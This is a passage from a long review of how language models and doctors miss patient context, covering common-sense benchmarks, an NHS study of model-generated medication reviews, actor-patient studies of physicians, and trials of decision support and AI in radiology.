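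Jo attributes the improvement to the step in which the model states the task. In all 17 correct replies, the stated task was about getting the car to the car wash, and in the three wrong ones it was about getting the person there. A language model produces its reply piece by piece, with each piece depending on the text so far, so once the reply contains a goal that includes the car, "drive" is the natural continuation. This explanation fits the results, but Jo didn't vary the task statement independently, so a good statement may just be an early sign of a reply that was going to be right anyway.

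When a reply was wrong, Jo followed up with "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" With no other instructions, the model corrected itself in 95% of trials. But the follow-up question contains the common sense that the model failed to apply, so only an operator who had already noticed the mistake would think to ask it, and that operator wouldn't need the correction.

In a second study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) put the same four steps into the prompt of a real product, the interview coach InterviewMate, whose instructions had grown to more than 60 lines as its developers added features. The model was now Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the original ten-line prompt, it recommended driving in all 100 trials, and every reply mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. With the product's prompt, it recommended driving in none of 20 trials with one user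 profile and in six of 20 with another.

Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which push the model to answer before it has reasoned. In a separate trial, one reply did begin by recommending a walk, then went through the four steps and ended by telling the user to drive. The main results fit this explanation less well. In the condition with no correct answers, none of the 20 replies mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, though at least some would have if the model had reasoned soundly but too late. The product's prompt also asked for answers of 30 to 60 words and cast the model as a job candidate, and either could have kept it from working through the steps. Jo tested only the two prompt lengths and didn't try Sonnet 4.6 without any instructions, so it isn't clear how much the short prompt contributed to the model's perfect score.

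A hospital that buys software built on a language model can't rely on tests of the model alone. The same model, asked the same question, went from always right to always wrong because of instructions that the person asking would never see.

### How far the failures extend

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) uses 100 questions of 20 kinds to test whether similar errors occur elsewhere. One is whether somebody whose internet connection is down should google the solution or call the provider. Among eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking did best, at 80.3%, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini did worst, at 39.7%. Questions in which an object has to come along, like the car to the car wash, were one of the two hardest kinds, averaging 40%. Extended thinking added only about three points overall.

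The results for individual kinds of question are fragile. Each kind has only five questions, and although Tang reports running each question ten times, the totals of 300 answers per model match only three runs. A single answer therefore changes a model's score for a kind by almost seven points. Tang also tested no people and assumed they would find the questions trivial, which Wunderlich's survey gives some reason to doubt. However, a larger test by Li and colleagues, with 142 questions and 14 models, supports the finding about objects. The models averaged 61.5% when something had to be at the destination, and between 82% and 93% on other kinds of hidden requirement.

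These percentages don't estimate how often models give bad advice in ordinary use. Measuring that would require ordinary requests, such as real patient records. Wu and colleagues kept a request only if it made a strong model fail, and rewrote those whose trap the model spotted too easily. They state that they designed SaliTrap to expose weaknesses, not to measure how often they occur in everyday use. Results also depend heavily on the choice of questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most selective of the ten models on the paired questions, slightly ahead of the human raters, but avoided only 14.4% of the traps in SaliTrap. The paired questions are short and offer two options, while SaliTrap's requests are full of figures and mostly ask for a calculation or a plan.

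Developers have since replaced the models in these studies with newer ones, and none of the studies covers a model released after July 2026. Progress within the model families was quick but uneven. GPT-5.4 scored 31 points higher than GPT-4o on BrainBench, but in Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a later poll of 35 models, 22 still recommended walking and 12 recommended driving. The car wash question will probably become less useful as a test, because newer models may be trained on thousands of people's explanations of the answer. A model could learn the answer that way and still make other common-sense mistakes, such as scheduling 38 trips with the funnel.

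## Medication reviews in English general practice

In December 2025, Oliver Normand and colleagues released *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, which used the records of real patients in England.

The task was a structured medication review (SMR), in which a pharmacist or doctor goes through everything a patient takes and decides what to stop, start or change. In The Pharmaceutical Journal's *SMRs cut prescribing of potentially inappropriate medicines by up to 40%*, Danny Bartlett, who trains primary care staff in south-east England, says a good review covers whether each drug is suitable, whether anyone is monitoring it, and "how the patient's actually coping with it". The National Health Service (NHS) doesn't have the capacity to meet its targets for these reviews, so software that could do part of the work would help.

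The software in this study was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, which allowed the researchers to use this one inside a secure NHS system. For each patient, the model received coded diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and hospital stays in date order, but no free-text clinical notes. It had to list the problems that needed action and propose a specific remedy. It had one attempt and could not use a drug reference or ask questions, such as how the patient was coping.

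### Right that something was wrong

The researchers chose 300 patients from Cheshire and Merseyside and excluded 23 whose data were too poor. A third of the 300 had triggered standard warning rules for dangerous prescribing, such as a beta-blocker for someone with asthma. Another third resembled them in age and number of drugs but had triggered no rule. The final third came from the wider group of patients who had triggered no rule, and the model had flagged half of this third. The sample therefore contained a much higher proportion of difficult cases than a practice normally sees.

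One clinician with expertise in medication safety, who had no part in developing the system, graded all 277 reviews. The clinician saw the record given to the model alongside the model's answer, marked each problem and remedy as right or wrong, and noted anything missing.

The clinician found that 206 of the 277 patients had a problem that needed action. The model flagged all 206, and wrongly flagged 12 of the other 71. It identified every problem correctly in 121 of the 206 patients, and for 71 of those it also proposed a fully correct remedy. Including the 59 patients it correctly did not flag, the model got 130 of the 277 reviews fully right (46.9%). Among patients with a problem, it was fully right in only 34%.

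This suggests using the model to decide which patients a pharmacist should see, and leaving the remedy to the pharmacist. Even this use would save less work than the perfect detection rate implies, because Normand and colleagues estimate that the model would flag 46% of ordinary patients. The model also did worst for patients on many drugs, where help would be most valuable. On a scale from 0 to 1, its reviews averaged 0.65 for patients on 15 or more drugs, compared with 0.83 for those on up to four.

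### Five causes of failure

Normand and colleagues identified 178 failures and sorted them by cause. They attribute 153 of them (86%) to contextual reasoning, which covers the first four causes in the table.

| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| Acting too soon on uncertain information | 51 |
| Applying a guideline without fitting it to the patient | 49 |
| Misunderstanding how care works in practice | 30 |
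| Taking steps in an unsafe order | 23 |
| Getting a fact wrong | 25 |

One patient in the first group was a woman of 32 who was still receiving the combined contraceptive pill, though her record showed a pregnancy five months earlier. The model recommended stopping the pill immediately. But she might have lost the pregnancy since then, and stopping the pill could have left her without contraception. Somebody needed to find out whether she was still pregnant. In 42 of the 51 failures, the model similarly acted before gathering information. The other nine were oversights, such as not noticing that a patient on the arthritis drug methotrexate lacked the folic acid that should go with it.

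Following guidelines led the model to a wrong recommendation for a woman of 80 with heart disease, heart failure, kidney disease and severe frailty. She had stopped taking aspirin, a statin and two other heart drugs nine months earlier. The model treated each missing drug as an omission and recommended restarting all four. Restarting them might have been right for a younger, stronger patient, but the clinician considered stopping them appropriate for someone near the end of her life.

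A 39-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes had no insulin prescription in her general practice record, so the model recommended starting insulin urgently. The clinician reasoned that she must already be getting it, because people with type 1 diabetes depend on insulin. A hospital was probably supplying it through a pump, and hospital supplies don't appear in the general practice record. This is the reverse of Mrs Hart's situation, since the woman was almost certainly getting insulin that her record omitted.

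The model recommended that a 27-year-old woman with severe obesity stop her contraceptive pill before discussing alternatives, on the grounds that her obesity made the pill less effective. This would have left her without contraception in the meantime, increasing the risk of pregnancy that the advice was supposed to reduce.

Some of the factual errors were inventions. Monomil XL is a brand of isosorbide mononitrate, a drug for angina. The model misidentified it in three reviews, as a product containing the blood thinner clopidogrel in one, a calcium channel blocker in another and an opioid in the third. Looking the brand up in a drug database would have prevented all three mistakes, but such lookups could address only some of the factual errors, which made up 14% of failures.

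### The two ramipril prescriptions

A 56-year-old woman with several illnesses had two current prescriptions for ramipril, a blood-pressure drug, one for 2.5 mg and one for 1.25 mg. The model reported that she was getting the same drug twice and therefore too much of it. It recommended stopping the 1.25 mg tablet.

The clinician said her doctor meant her to take both tablets, for a daily total of 3.75 mg. No single tablet contains that amount, so the doctor had combined two strengths. (Three 1.25 mg tablets would give the same dose, but she would have to take one more tablet.) There was no overdose, and stopping the smaller tablet would have cut her dose by a third.

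The model's instructions already stated that doctors commonly issue duplicate prescriptions to reach a dose that one prescription can't provide. To apply this rule, the model had to add the two doses and consider whether anyone makes a 3.75 mg tablet. It may not have known which strengths exist. For another woman, who took 2 mg and 4 mg tablets of a similar drug, perindopril, it recommended a single 6 mg tablet, which doesn't exist.

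Knowing the rule and the tablet sizes isn't always enough, because a patient with two prescriptions may be taking only one. A pregnant woman of 30 had one prescription for 225 mg of the antidepressant venlafaxine once a day and another for 150 mg twice a day. The model added them to get 525 mg a day and recommended stopping both, but the first prescription had replaced the second. The model also warned of a dangerous double dose for a man of 95 with prescriptions for ramipril and quinapril, which do the same job. He had been prescribed ramipril because quinapril was out of stock.

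In the last two cases, a remark in the record explained what was going on. Without one, a pharmacist can ask the patient which tablets she takes in the morning. The researchers couldn't do that, because the NHS had removed the patients' identities from the data. So the 3.75 mg dose is an expert's reading of the record, which neither the woman nor her doctor confirmed.

### How much harm the advice would have done

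An experienced clinician also rated the harm that would probably result if somebody followed the faulty advice without checking it. The clinician expected no harm in 48.3% of cases, mild harm in 43.5%, and moderate harm, meaning extra treatment or permanent damage, in 7.5%. One case was rated potentially severe, and none was rated likely to be fatal. The paper presents these percentages as shares of the 178 failures, but they can't be produced from that total. They do fit a total of 147, the number of patients whose reviews were not fully correct. If 147 is the right total, following the advice unchecked would probably have caused at least moderate harm to 12 of the 277 patients.

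The potentially severe case involved a 76-year-old woman with heart failure and atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) who had recently started taking verapamil. The model correctly flagged verapamil as unsafe in heart failure and recommended stopping it immediately. But she was taking it to control her heart rate. The clinician would first have found out why she was taking it, then considered safer alternatives and spoken to a specialist.

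The researchers' instructions may have encouraged this answer. They told the model to be specific and decisive, and their example of a correct recommendation began "Stop verapamil immediately". That example addressed a different danger, taking verapamil with a beta-blocker, but it presented stopping a drug abruptly as good practice.

Normand and colleagues caution that the low harm ratings may be due more to the task than to the model, because reviewing long-term medicines has less potential for severe harm than emergency prescribing does.

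### Was it context or knowledge?

The 86% figure depends on how the researchers separated reasoning errors from knowledge errors, and some of their classifications are debatable. The model proposed reducing one man's dose of the blood thinner apixaban because of a kidney test result, although the guideline also requires that the patient be over 80 or weigh less than 60 kg. The researchers classed this as applying a threshold too rigidly, but the model may have had the rule wrong, which would be a knowledge error.

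Normand and colleagues describe the 30 failures about how care works as a gap in the model's basic knowledge, since few texts explain British prescribing habits. The nine oversights in the first group also look more like lapses of knowledge or attention than misjudgements of context. Reclassifying both sets as non-contextual leaves 114 contextual failures out of 178, or 64%. Contextual failures then outnumber the others by less than two to one, rather than six to one.

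The test's design probably caused some of the failures. In 54 of them, including 12 from the group about unsafe steps, the model should have gathered information before acting. It could recommend a missing blood test, but it couldn't ask questions, and its instructions ruled out simply referring the patient to a specialist. A doctor working under those rules might have looked overconfident too. Normand and colleagues acknowledge that their demand for decisive action may have contributed.

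It is harder to judge how much the missing notes contributed to the mistake. Notes would normally include a doctor's reasons for taking a frail woman off her heart drugs, and the researchers accept that the model needed more of this kind of information. But the clinician recognised the mistake without the notes. The model was also instructed to consider whether a patient was near the end of life, and not to insist on preventive drugs for the very frail. The information it had was enough to suggest that somebody had stopped the drugs on purpose.

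The study also could not count advice that failed because of something missing from the coded record, since the clinician had only that record. If Mrs Hart had been in the sample, the clinician might well have marked the second injection as correct. The 86% is therefore a share of only those failures that an expert could recognise from the record.

### Grading with the answer in view

The flight-planning experiment showed that a ready-made route could bias experienced pilots towards it. The clinician in this study faced a similar risk because the model's answer was on the screen during grading. Normand and colleagues call the resulting tendency to agree with the model "anchoring bias" and estimated its size from the model's inconsistency.

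They ran the model ten times on each patient. When it had flagged a patient the first time, it did so again in 96.4% of later runs. When it had not, it left the patient unflagged in only 62.9%. The clinician had seen only the first answer. If that answer had not influenced the grading, later answers should agree with the clinician about as often as the first one did. The expected number of agreements is

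206 × 0.964 + 71 × 0.629 ≈ 243

which is 87.8% of the 277 patients. The first answer agreed with the clinician in 95.7%. Normand and colleagues take the difference, 7.9 percentage points, as the minimum effect of anchoring.

The calculation is rough because it assumes the model initially flagged none of the 71 patients without a problem, when it had flagged 12 of them. Handling those 12 separately lowers the expected agreement to about 85%, which widens the gap.

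The perfect detection rate looks doubtful. The clinician found nothing to act on in any of the 59 patients the model had not flagged, yet the model would flag more than a third of them on a second attempt. Those new flags might all be false alarms, or the clinician might have agreed with some of them if shown a different answer.

The estimate covers only whether a patient needed action. No comparable figure exists for the problems and remedies, which determine the 46.9%. A grader may accept a plausible remedy that they would not have proposed, so the share of fully correct reviews could be below 46.9%. However, the clinician found problems that the model missed in at least 28 patients, so they were not simply approving the model's answers.

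Only one clinician did the grading, and a second would have helped because experts differ. The clinician rejected 22 of 73 warnings from the standard prescribing rules, including four of the ten about beta-blockers and asthma. The rules may not have accounted for the patients' circumstances, or another clinician might have accepted the warnings.

The researchers had looked for an answer key that didn't depend on anyone's judgement, and they tried using the codes recorded for past medication reviews. Patients' medicines changed within three months after 30.8% of reviews coded as finding a problem and 30.2% of reviews coded as finding none, so the codes were useless for this purpose.

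### What a model would need to handle context

Michelle Li, Marinka Zitnik and colleagues discuss this type of mistake in *Scaling medical AI across clinical contexts*, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They define contextual errors as outputs that "appear plausible but miss critical patient or situational information". The paper's preprint, *One Patient, Many Contexts*, cites a book by Weiner and Schwartz on contextual errors in health care, and its definition also covers context that the model has but misinterprets. This broader definition fits the ramipril case better, because no context was missing there.

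One of the preprint's examples is a patient who comes to an emergency department with severe symptoms, often misses check-ups, and has never followed up a referral to a cancer specialist. Reminding the patient to make the appointment won't help if they live far from the clinic, have no transport or childcare, or can't take time off work. Zitnik and colleagues suggest a chatbot that monitors the symptoms at home and keeps the medical team informed. This would be useful, but the patient still wouldn't have seen the specialist, and a lift to the clinic might help more.

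In another example, a patient with a rare disease of both nerves and lungs may see a neurologist and a lung specialist, each of whom considers only part of the illness. For people with HIV, the World Health Organization recommends a preventive tuberculosis drug wherever tuberculosis is common, but the best time to start it depends on local risk and on whether patients can keep taking it.

As a remedy, Zitnik and colleagues propose context switching, in which a model would adjust its reasoning to the patient, the place, the person using it and the data available, without being retrained for each setting. They want developers to train models on data that reflect local practice and on real conversations with patients. The model should detect missing information and adapt, for instance by passing parts of a case to specialised components. Tests should cover many settings and include practical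 outcomes, such as whether patients turn up for appointments.

The article describes a vision but reports no experiment. The ramipril case gives some reason for doubt, because the model misread the prescriptions even though its instructions described the local practice. The proposal to track appointments is more promising. If patients keep failing to attend, the advice isn't working, and a clinic can detect this even when its records don't show why.

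### Fuller records and newer models

Free-text notes contain clues that codes leave out. In *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026), a study of clinicians using a language model to extract information from patient charts, one participant described telling assistants to check the latest notes for mentions of a walking aid or a nursing home when nobody has recorded a patient's general fitness. The reader therefore needs to know what a walking aid implies, as well as having the notes.

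*Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance* tested this with years of documentation on patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. Performance reached the same limit whether the model was given the full record or retrieved the relevant passages. Written protocols describing how specialists reason raised performance above that limit, but with the longest records they helped only when the system carried them out step by step, planning and collecting evidence as it went. The best version agreed with expert oncologists about as well as the oncologists agreed with one another.

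This supports Normand and colleagues' view that more information alone won't fix the problem. It's less clear how far the result extends to medication reviews, where even the longest record may lack the deciding fact.

Normand and colleagues suggest letting the model request more information. That would remove an artificial restriction, but the model would also have to identify what to request. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) describes earlier research in which models performed worse when they had to ask follow-up questions, work with incomplete information or revise a decision as new details emerged.

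The researchers sorted failures by cause only for gpt-oss-120b, so the five causes may also appear in different proportions with another model. The secure NHS system couldn't run the largest models. Three smaller ones scored worse, but the answer key came from the clinician's comments on gpt-oss-120b, which probably gave that model an advantage. Setting gpt-oss-120b to reason for longer didn't help, because it then raised more false alarms.

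Stronger models still make some of the same mistakes. *RxEval* (2026), a test of drug recommendations based on American hospital records, found that frontier models overlooked documented allergies and failed to draw clinical conclusions from observations. A documented allergy is among the clearest kinds of context because it does not have to be inferred.

### When a clinician makes the decision

A general practice would give the model's review to a pharmacist or doctor, and studies of clinicians working with a model are more encouraging. According to *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, Ong and colleagues found that a language model and a physician together detected significantly more medication errors than either did alone. Normand and colleagues also cite a trial by Korom and colleagues covering 39,849 clinic visits in Nairobi. Clinicians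 with a program based on GPT-4o made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it, but patients' short-term outcomes did not differ significantly.

As in the blood-bank experiment, these totals don't separate contextual errors from the rest, so the improvement could be mostly in wrong doses and overlooked drug interactions. A family doctor may know that the 32-year-old woman is no longer pregnant, or why the 80-year-old stopped her heart drugs, while the clinician who graded the model didn't know such things. But the doctor must have asked the patient to know them, and doctors sometimes overlook such circumstances too.

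## Whether doctors notice a patient's circumstances, and software that prompts them

The clinician who graded the medication reviews had only a record, but a doctor seeing a patient can ask about their circumstances. Weiner, Schwartz, Weaver and colleagues (2010) measured how often doctors do this in *Contextual errors and failures in individualizing patient care*. They sent actors posing as patients to 111 internal medicine doctors at 14 practices. The doctors had agreed to take part but didn't know which patients were actors.

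### Two clues and four versions

In one of the four cases the researchers wrote, a 42-year-old man goes to the doctor because his asthma is getting worse, and mentions that he coughs at night and has lost his job. The cough suggests acid reflux, which can aggravate asthma. The lost job suggests that he no longer has health insurance and can't afford his inhaler. Researchers call such clues red flags, and Binns-Calvey, Sharma and colleagues explain in *Listening to the Patient* (2020) that patients often give them without meaning to.

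The actor gave both clues in every version of the case, so the doctor couldn't tell from them which version it was. Only the answers to follow-up questions differed. The percentages below cover all four cases, not just the asthma one.

| Version | What the asthma patient reveals if asked | What the plan should deal with | Visits with an error-free plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Neither clue leads anywhere | The asthma, in the usual way | 73% |
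| Medically complicated | He has reflux | The reflux | 38% |
| Complicated by life circumstances | He can't afford the inhaler | The cost of the inhaler | 22% |
| Both | He has reflux and can't afford the inhaler | The reflux and the cost | 9% |

In the third version, the doctor should ask whether losing the job has made it harder for the patient to get his medicine. Once the patient explains that he can't afford his inhaler, the plan changes from a higher dose to a drug he can pay for. A doctor who doesn't ask may prescribe more of the drug he can't afford, which would be as useless as Mrs Hart's second injection.

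The doctors followed up 63% of the medical clues and 51% of the clues about circumstances. Asking was usually necessary for an error-free plan, but it wasn't enough. The doctors made error-free plans in 73% of visits in the plain version and 22% of visits in the version with a life circumstance. Dividing 22 by 73 roughly corrects for the errors they made even in the plain version, and suggests that they dealt properly with the life circumstance in about 30% of visits. If nearly all the doctors who did so had asked about it, then about two in five of those who asked still didn't fit the plan to the answer.

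The same correction gives 52% for the medical complication. If doctors missed the two problems independently, they would have handled both correctly, with no other error, in about 11% of visits. The actual figure was 9%, so there is little sign that dealing with one problem distracted them from the other.

Lack of time doesn't seem to explain why doctors miss a patient's circumstances. According to Medical Xpress' *Physicians perform poorly when patients need special care* (2010), doctors who noticed and dealt with the circumstances spent no longer with the patient, on average, than those who missed them. Weiner had expected them to take longer. He blames medical training, and told American Medical News (2013) that doctors have "a biomedical bias".

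The percentages don't measure how often doctors make contextual errors in ordinary practice, because there were only four cases and every visit gave the doctor an opportunity to make one. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement estimates that contextual errors occur in about 15% of medical encounters.

Hospitals would find few of these errors by reading their own medical records, because a doctor who never asks about a patient's job can still write a sensible-looking note about asthma. In *Uncharted territory*, Schwartz, Weiner and colleagues estimated that the errors in 399 of the actors' visits would have cost about $174,000, of which only $8,745 could be detected from the records. Schwartz and Weiner own a consulting company that offers this kind of testing with actors, though it had received no fees when the paper appeared. Their financial interest is a reason to want other groups to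 repeat the work.

### Real patients with hidden recorders

Actors allow a fair comparison because they stick to a script, but real patients have more varied problems. For *Patient-Centered Decision Making and Health Care Outcomes* (2013), Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues had patients at two clinics for US military veterans secretly record their appointments. The doctors, residents still in specialist training, had consented to being recorded.

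For each clue, a coder first wrote down the question a doctor ought to ask, then listened for a similar one. The example for a patient whose diabetes had got out of control, which would suit Mrs Hart, was to ask "What do you think is going on in your life" that might explain this.

The recordings contained 548 clues, and the residents asked about 177 of them (32%). The rate was 44% for clues involving diabetes but only 17% for those involving missed appointments. Patients revealed 208 relevant circumstances, either when asked or unprompted, and the residents took 123 of them (59%) into account in the plan. The true share is probably lower, because if a doctor didn't ask about a circumstance and the patient didn't mention it, the coders couldn't know to count it as missed.

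The researchers then followed the patients' records for up to nine months. The original problem improved in 71% of cases where the plan had addressed the circumstance, compared with 46% where it hadn't. The difference was significant, but the study was observational, and doctors who notice circumstances may be better doctors in other ways.

The difference a fitted plan made also varied with the type of problem. In the published counts, missed medication, diabetes and high blood pressure, taken together, improved at nearly the same rate whether the plan was fitted to the patient's circumstances (43 of 51 cases) or not (18 of 22). Missed appointments and tests improved in 14 of 18 cases with a fitted plan and 4 of 16 without one. Weiner and colleagues caution that these subgroups are small. Still, the evidence that attention to circumstances helps people keep appointments is stronger than the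 evidence that it lowers their blood sugar.

### A trial of prompts in the patient record

Feedback can prompt doctors to ask more about patients' circumstances. *Evaluation of a Patient-Collected Audio Audit and Feedback Quality Improvement Program* describes a programme for US veterans that gave clinicians regular summaries of what they had caught and missed in recorded visits. Over two years, the share of circumstances they addressed rose from 67% to 72%.

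Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Electronic Health Record Clinical Decision Support on Contextualization of Care*, tried decision-support software instead, in a randomised trial at two academic health centres in Chicago with 39 clinicians and 452 visits. Before each visit, the patient answered seven questions, for example about difficulty taking medicines as instructed. Anyone who answered yes could pick the reasons from a list. The software also searched the patient's record for missed appointments, repeated emergency visits, worsening diabetes or blood pressure, and care paid for by the patient.

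In 177 visits, chosen at random, the clinician saw the patient's questionnaire results in a box in the visit note. Some results also set off an alert that suggested help for the patient or warned against a plan that looked misguided. In the other 275 visits, patients filled in the same questionnaire, but the clinician saw neither results nor alerts. Patients recorded all the visits, and the people who coded the recordings didn't know which clinicians had received prompts.

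| | Without prompts | With prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Clues the clinician asked about | 50.2% | 59.4% |
| Circumstances the plan took into account | 50.1% | 57.7% |
| Clues that had improved or gone away at follow-up | 48.5% | 42.6% |

The first two differences were statistically significant after adjustment. The software made clinicians more likely to ask and more likely to act on what they learned, but they still did not ask about four in ten of the clues.

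The last row is the trial's main outcome, and it shows no benefit. Weiner and colleagues report an adjusted odds ratio for improvement of 0.96 (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 1.63), but their model held constant whether the plan had taken the circumstance into account. The software was supposed to help patients by improving their plans, so this ratio measures only any effect it had in other ways. The raw percentages do include the effect of better plans, and they are slightly worse with the prompts, though chance could explain a gap of that size.

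The trial was also far too small to detect the benefit one would expect. Across both groups, a plan that took the circumstance into account had about twice the odds of improvement, which would raise a 40% chance to about 59%. Suppose that this link is causal. The prompts increased the share of such plans by 7.6 percentage points, so they should increase the share of clues that improved by about

0.076 × 19 ≈ 1.4 percentage points

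Detecting that would take tens of thousands of clues, but the trial had only 892. It was designed on the assumption that the share of fitted plans would rise from 50% to 75%. The result therefore doesn't rule out a small benefit, but a hospital can't cite proven health improvements as a reason to buy the software.

### Being told and asking

Clinicians were much less likely to ask about a clue that the patient had ticked on the questionnaire than about one the patient mentioned aloud (odds ratio 0.15). Weiner and colleagues see this as a limitation of the technology, because doctors pay less attention to what the software shows them than to what the patient tells them. Earlier work they cite found the same, but their figure probably exaggerates the problem because it also includes the clinicians without prompts, who never saw the questionnaire.

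Circumstances that clinicians uncovered by asking were far more likely to affect the plan than others. Asking may make a doctor feel obliged to act on the answer, or doctors who ask may already care more about such things. The trial can't separate these explanations because doctors were not randomly assigned to ask.

A doctor who asks about a patient's circumstances may still be unable to solve the problem. Someone who uses an inhaler incorrectly may need only a few minutes of instruction, but someone with no transport needs help that only some clinics can offer. Weiner and colleagues mention a woman who had three avoidable emergency visits because she kept missing dialysis. Nobody had asked why, and a social worker then easily resolved the problem. In a clinic without a social worker, asking might have achieved little.

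### Software that listens to the visit

A questionnaire records only what patients report beforehand. Many clinics now use AI scribes, programs that listen to the conversation and draft the doctor's note. In Permanente Medicine's *How ambient AI can help identify patient social needs*, the physician and executive Kristine Lee argues that scribes can record problems such as lack of transport or money if they are designed to. Her claim comes from an organisation that provides care rather than from a trial.

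Early measurements are less encouraging. NEJM Clinician describes a test in which 11 AI scribes and three human clinicians wrote notes on five simulated primary care visits. HealthDay's *Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human Generated Visit Notes* reports that the human notes scored higher for all five visits. The scribes' largest deficit was in thoroughness, and a less thorough note might omit a patient's passing remark about a lost job.

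A fuller note doesn't guarantee action either. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (2026) compared notes from annual check-ups in the Boston area. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Scribes Note More Psychiatric Symptoms, Lead to Less Diagnosis, Treatment*, the study covered 20,302 check-ups, and notes written by AI scribes contained more psychiatric symptoms. But doctors diagnosed depression, prescribed an antidepressant or made a referral in only 14% of those visits, compared with 17% of the others. The study was retrospective, and the two groups of patients may have differed. *AI Hears More but Does Less in Primary Care* discusses two possible explanations. Doctors may engage less when software does more of the work, or the scribes may record symptoms that the doctor has already judged to be minor.

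Developers can also design software to remove the clue. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) examines why medical language models become less accurate when patients describe an illness in their own words. One method it tests has a model first extract the clinical facts and discard the rest. The instructions list details to remove, including "cannot afford", missed work and lack of insurance. This might help on an exam question about a diagnosis, but in the asthma case it would delete the reason the treatment had stopped working.

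Other software questions the patient before the appointment. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), patients talked to a system called AMIE up to five days before an urgent care visit, and the doctor received the transcript and a summary. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), clinicians rated 93.7% of sessions with an AI that prepares patients for a visit positively for medical safety, compared with 96.4% in the control group, a difference that was not significant. These ratings cover the conversation with the AI, whereas Weiner's coders checked whether the doctor's plan changed.

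Software that interviews patients also needs to use details that come up late in the conversation. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) found that language models doing emergency triage, which means deciding who needs care first, stuck to the patient's opening complaint. A model that did this with the asthma patient would be no better than the doctors at noticing the lost job.

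### Doctors who start from a recommendation

The 22% figure shows that doctors often don't ask the one question that would reveal the deciding fact, or don't use the answer. It is not an estimate of how often a doctor would correct bad advice from a language model, because the doctors whom the actors visited between 2007 and 2009 were making their own plans rather than checking a model's.

Starting from a recommendation could make doctors even less likely to ask about a patient's circumstances, just as a finished route made pilots look less closely at the storm on the Portland flight. The doctors who noticed these circumstances hadn't needed longer visits, so any time the software saves may not lead others to notice them.

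The recommendation could also help by giving the patient something to object to. In the interview study *On paper it was a surgical success*, specialists described cases in which they had taken a patient's circumstances into account, and the verbal clue they recognised most often was the patient's resistance to a treatment. If Mrs Hart is told she needs a second injection, she might ask who will give it to her. A pharmacist who approves the model's advice from the record alone, without anyone discussing the plan with her, would never hear that question.

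To find out which effect is larger, researchers could send the same actors to doctors who have seen a model's recommendation and to doctors who haven't. A third group of doctors could get the recommendation and a prompt to ask about the lost job. The Chicago trial gives some reason to expect the prompt would help, but its software prompted clinicians about patients' circumstances without first giving them a complete treatment plan to approve.

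## Chest X-rays: radiologists who know the patient's history

Radiologists usually receive some of the patient's circumstances in writing with the image, whereas a family doctor has to ask about something like a lost job, so researchers can use radiology to study how doctors use contextual information once they have it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) randomly varied whether radiologists saw the patient's history and whether they saw an AI's prediction. They released the first results in 2023 and a revised analysis in August 2026.

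The patient's history can help a radiologist interpret an ambiguous X-ray. A pale patch in the lung may be fluid, pus or blood. After an infection, it is probably pus from pneumonia, and a persistent cough would support that. If the patient has had no cough, the patch could be blood, which makes cancer more likely.

### Four versions of the same task

The 227 participants were professional radiologists. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and 33 worked for VinMec, a hospital group in Vietnam. They read the chest X-rays of 324 past Stanford patients. For each possible condition, they moved a slider to give the probability that the patient had it, and they recommended treatment or follow-up where they thought it necessary.

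The AI was CheXpert, a program trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It processes only the image and gives a probability for each condition. The participants knew this, because they had to answer a question about it correctly before they could start. The history consisted of the treating doctor's note, the patient's vital signs and any laboratory results. Some notes described the symptoms and what the doctor was worried about, while others contained only the word "Trauma".

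Every radiologist read some X-rays alone, some with the history, some with the AI's prediction and some with both. Agarwal and colleagues used three ways of ordering the readings, because each has a weakness that another avoids:

- 159 radiologists read 60 patients once each, 15 in each condition. Nobody could remember an earlier answer, but the researchers couldn't compare one radiologist's readings of the same patient.
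- The 33 radiologists in Vietnam read 60 patients in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart. This allows the direct comparison, provided that the radiologists had forgotten their earlier readings. AI predictions from an earlier session had no visible effect on later answers, which suggests that they had.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it, and had the history for half of them. Forgetting doesn't matter here, but an answer could change because of the second look rather than the AI.

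The researchers judged the answers against those of five chest specialists at Mount Sinai Hospital, each with at least ten years' experience, who read all 324 X-rays together with the histories. A condition counted as present if the specialists' average probability for it was above 50%, so "accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with the panel.

### What the history and the AI changed

The main measure is the distance between a radiologist's probability and the panel's verdict, which is 1 if the panel considers the condition present and 0 if it considers it absent. A radiologist who gives a probability of 70% for a condition the panel considers present is 0.3 away. The averages below, calculated from the paper's estimated effects, cover two broad findings, a pale patch anywhere in the lungs and an abnormality of the heart or the middle of the chest.

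| What the radiologist saw | Average distance from the panel's verdict |
|---|---|
| X-ray alone | 0.226 |
| X-ray and history | 0.217 |
| X-ray and AI prediction | 0.229 |
| All three | 0.221 |

The history reduced the distance by 0.009, or 4.0% (standard error 0.004, p < 0.05). The AI's prediction increased it by 0.003 (standard error 0.004), which could easily be due to chance. The AI's true effect could plausibly be anything from a benefit half the size of the history's to a harm slightly larger than the history's benefit.

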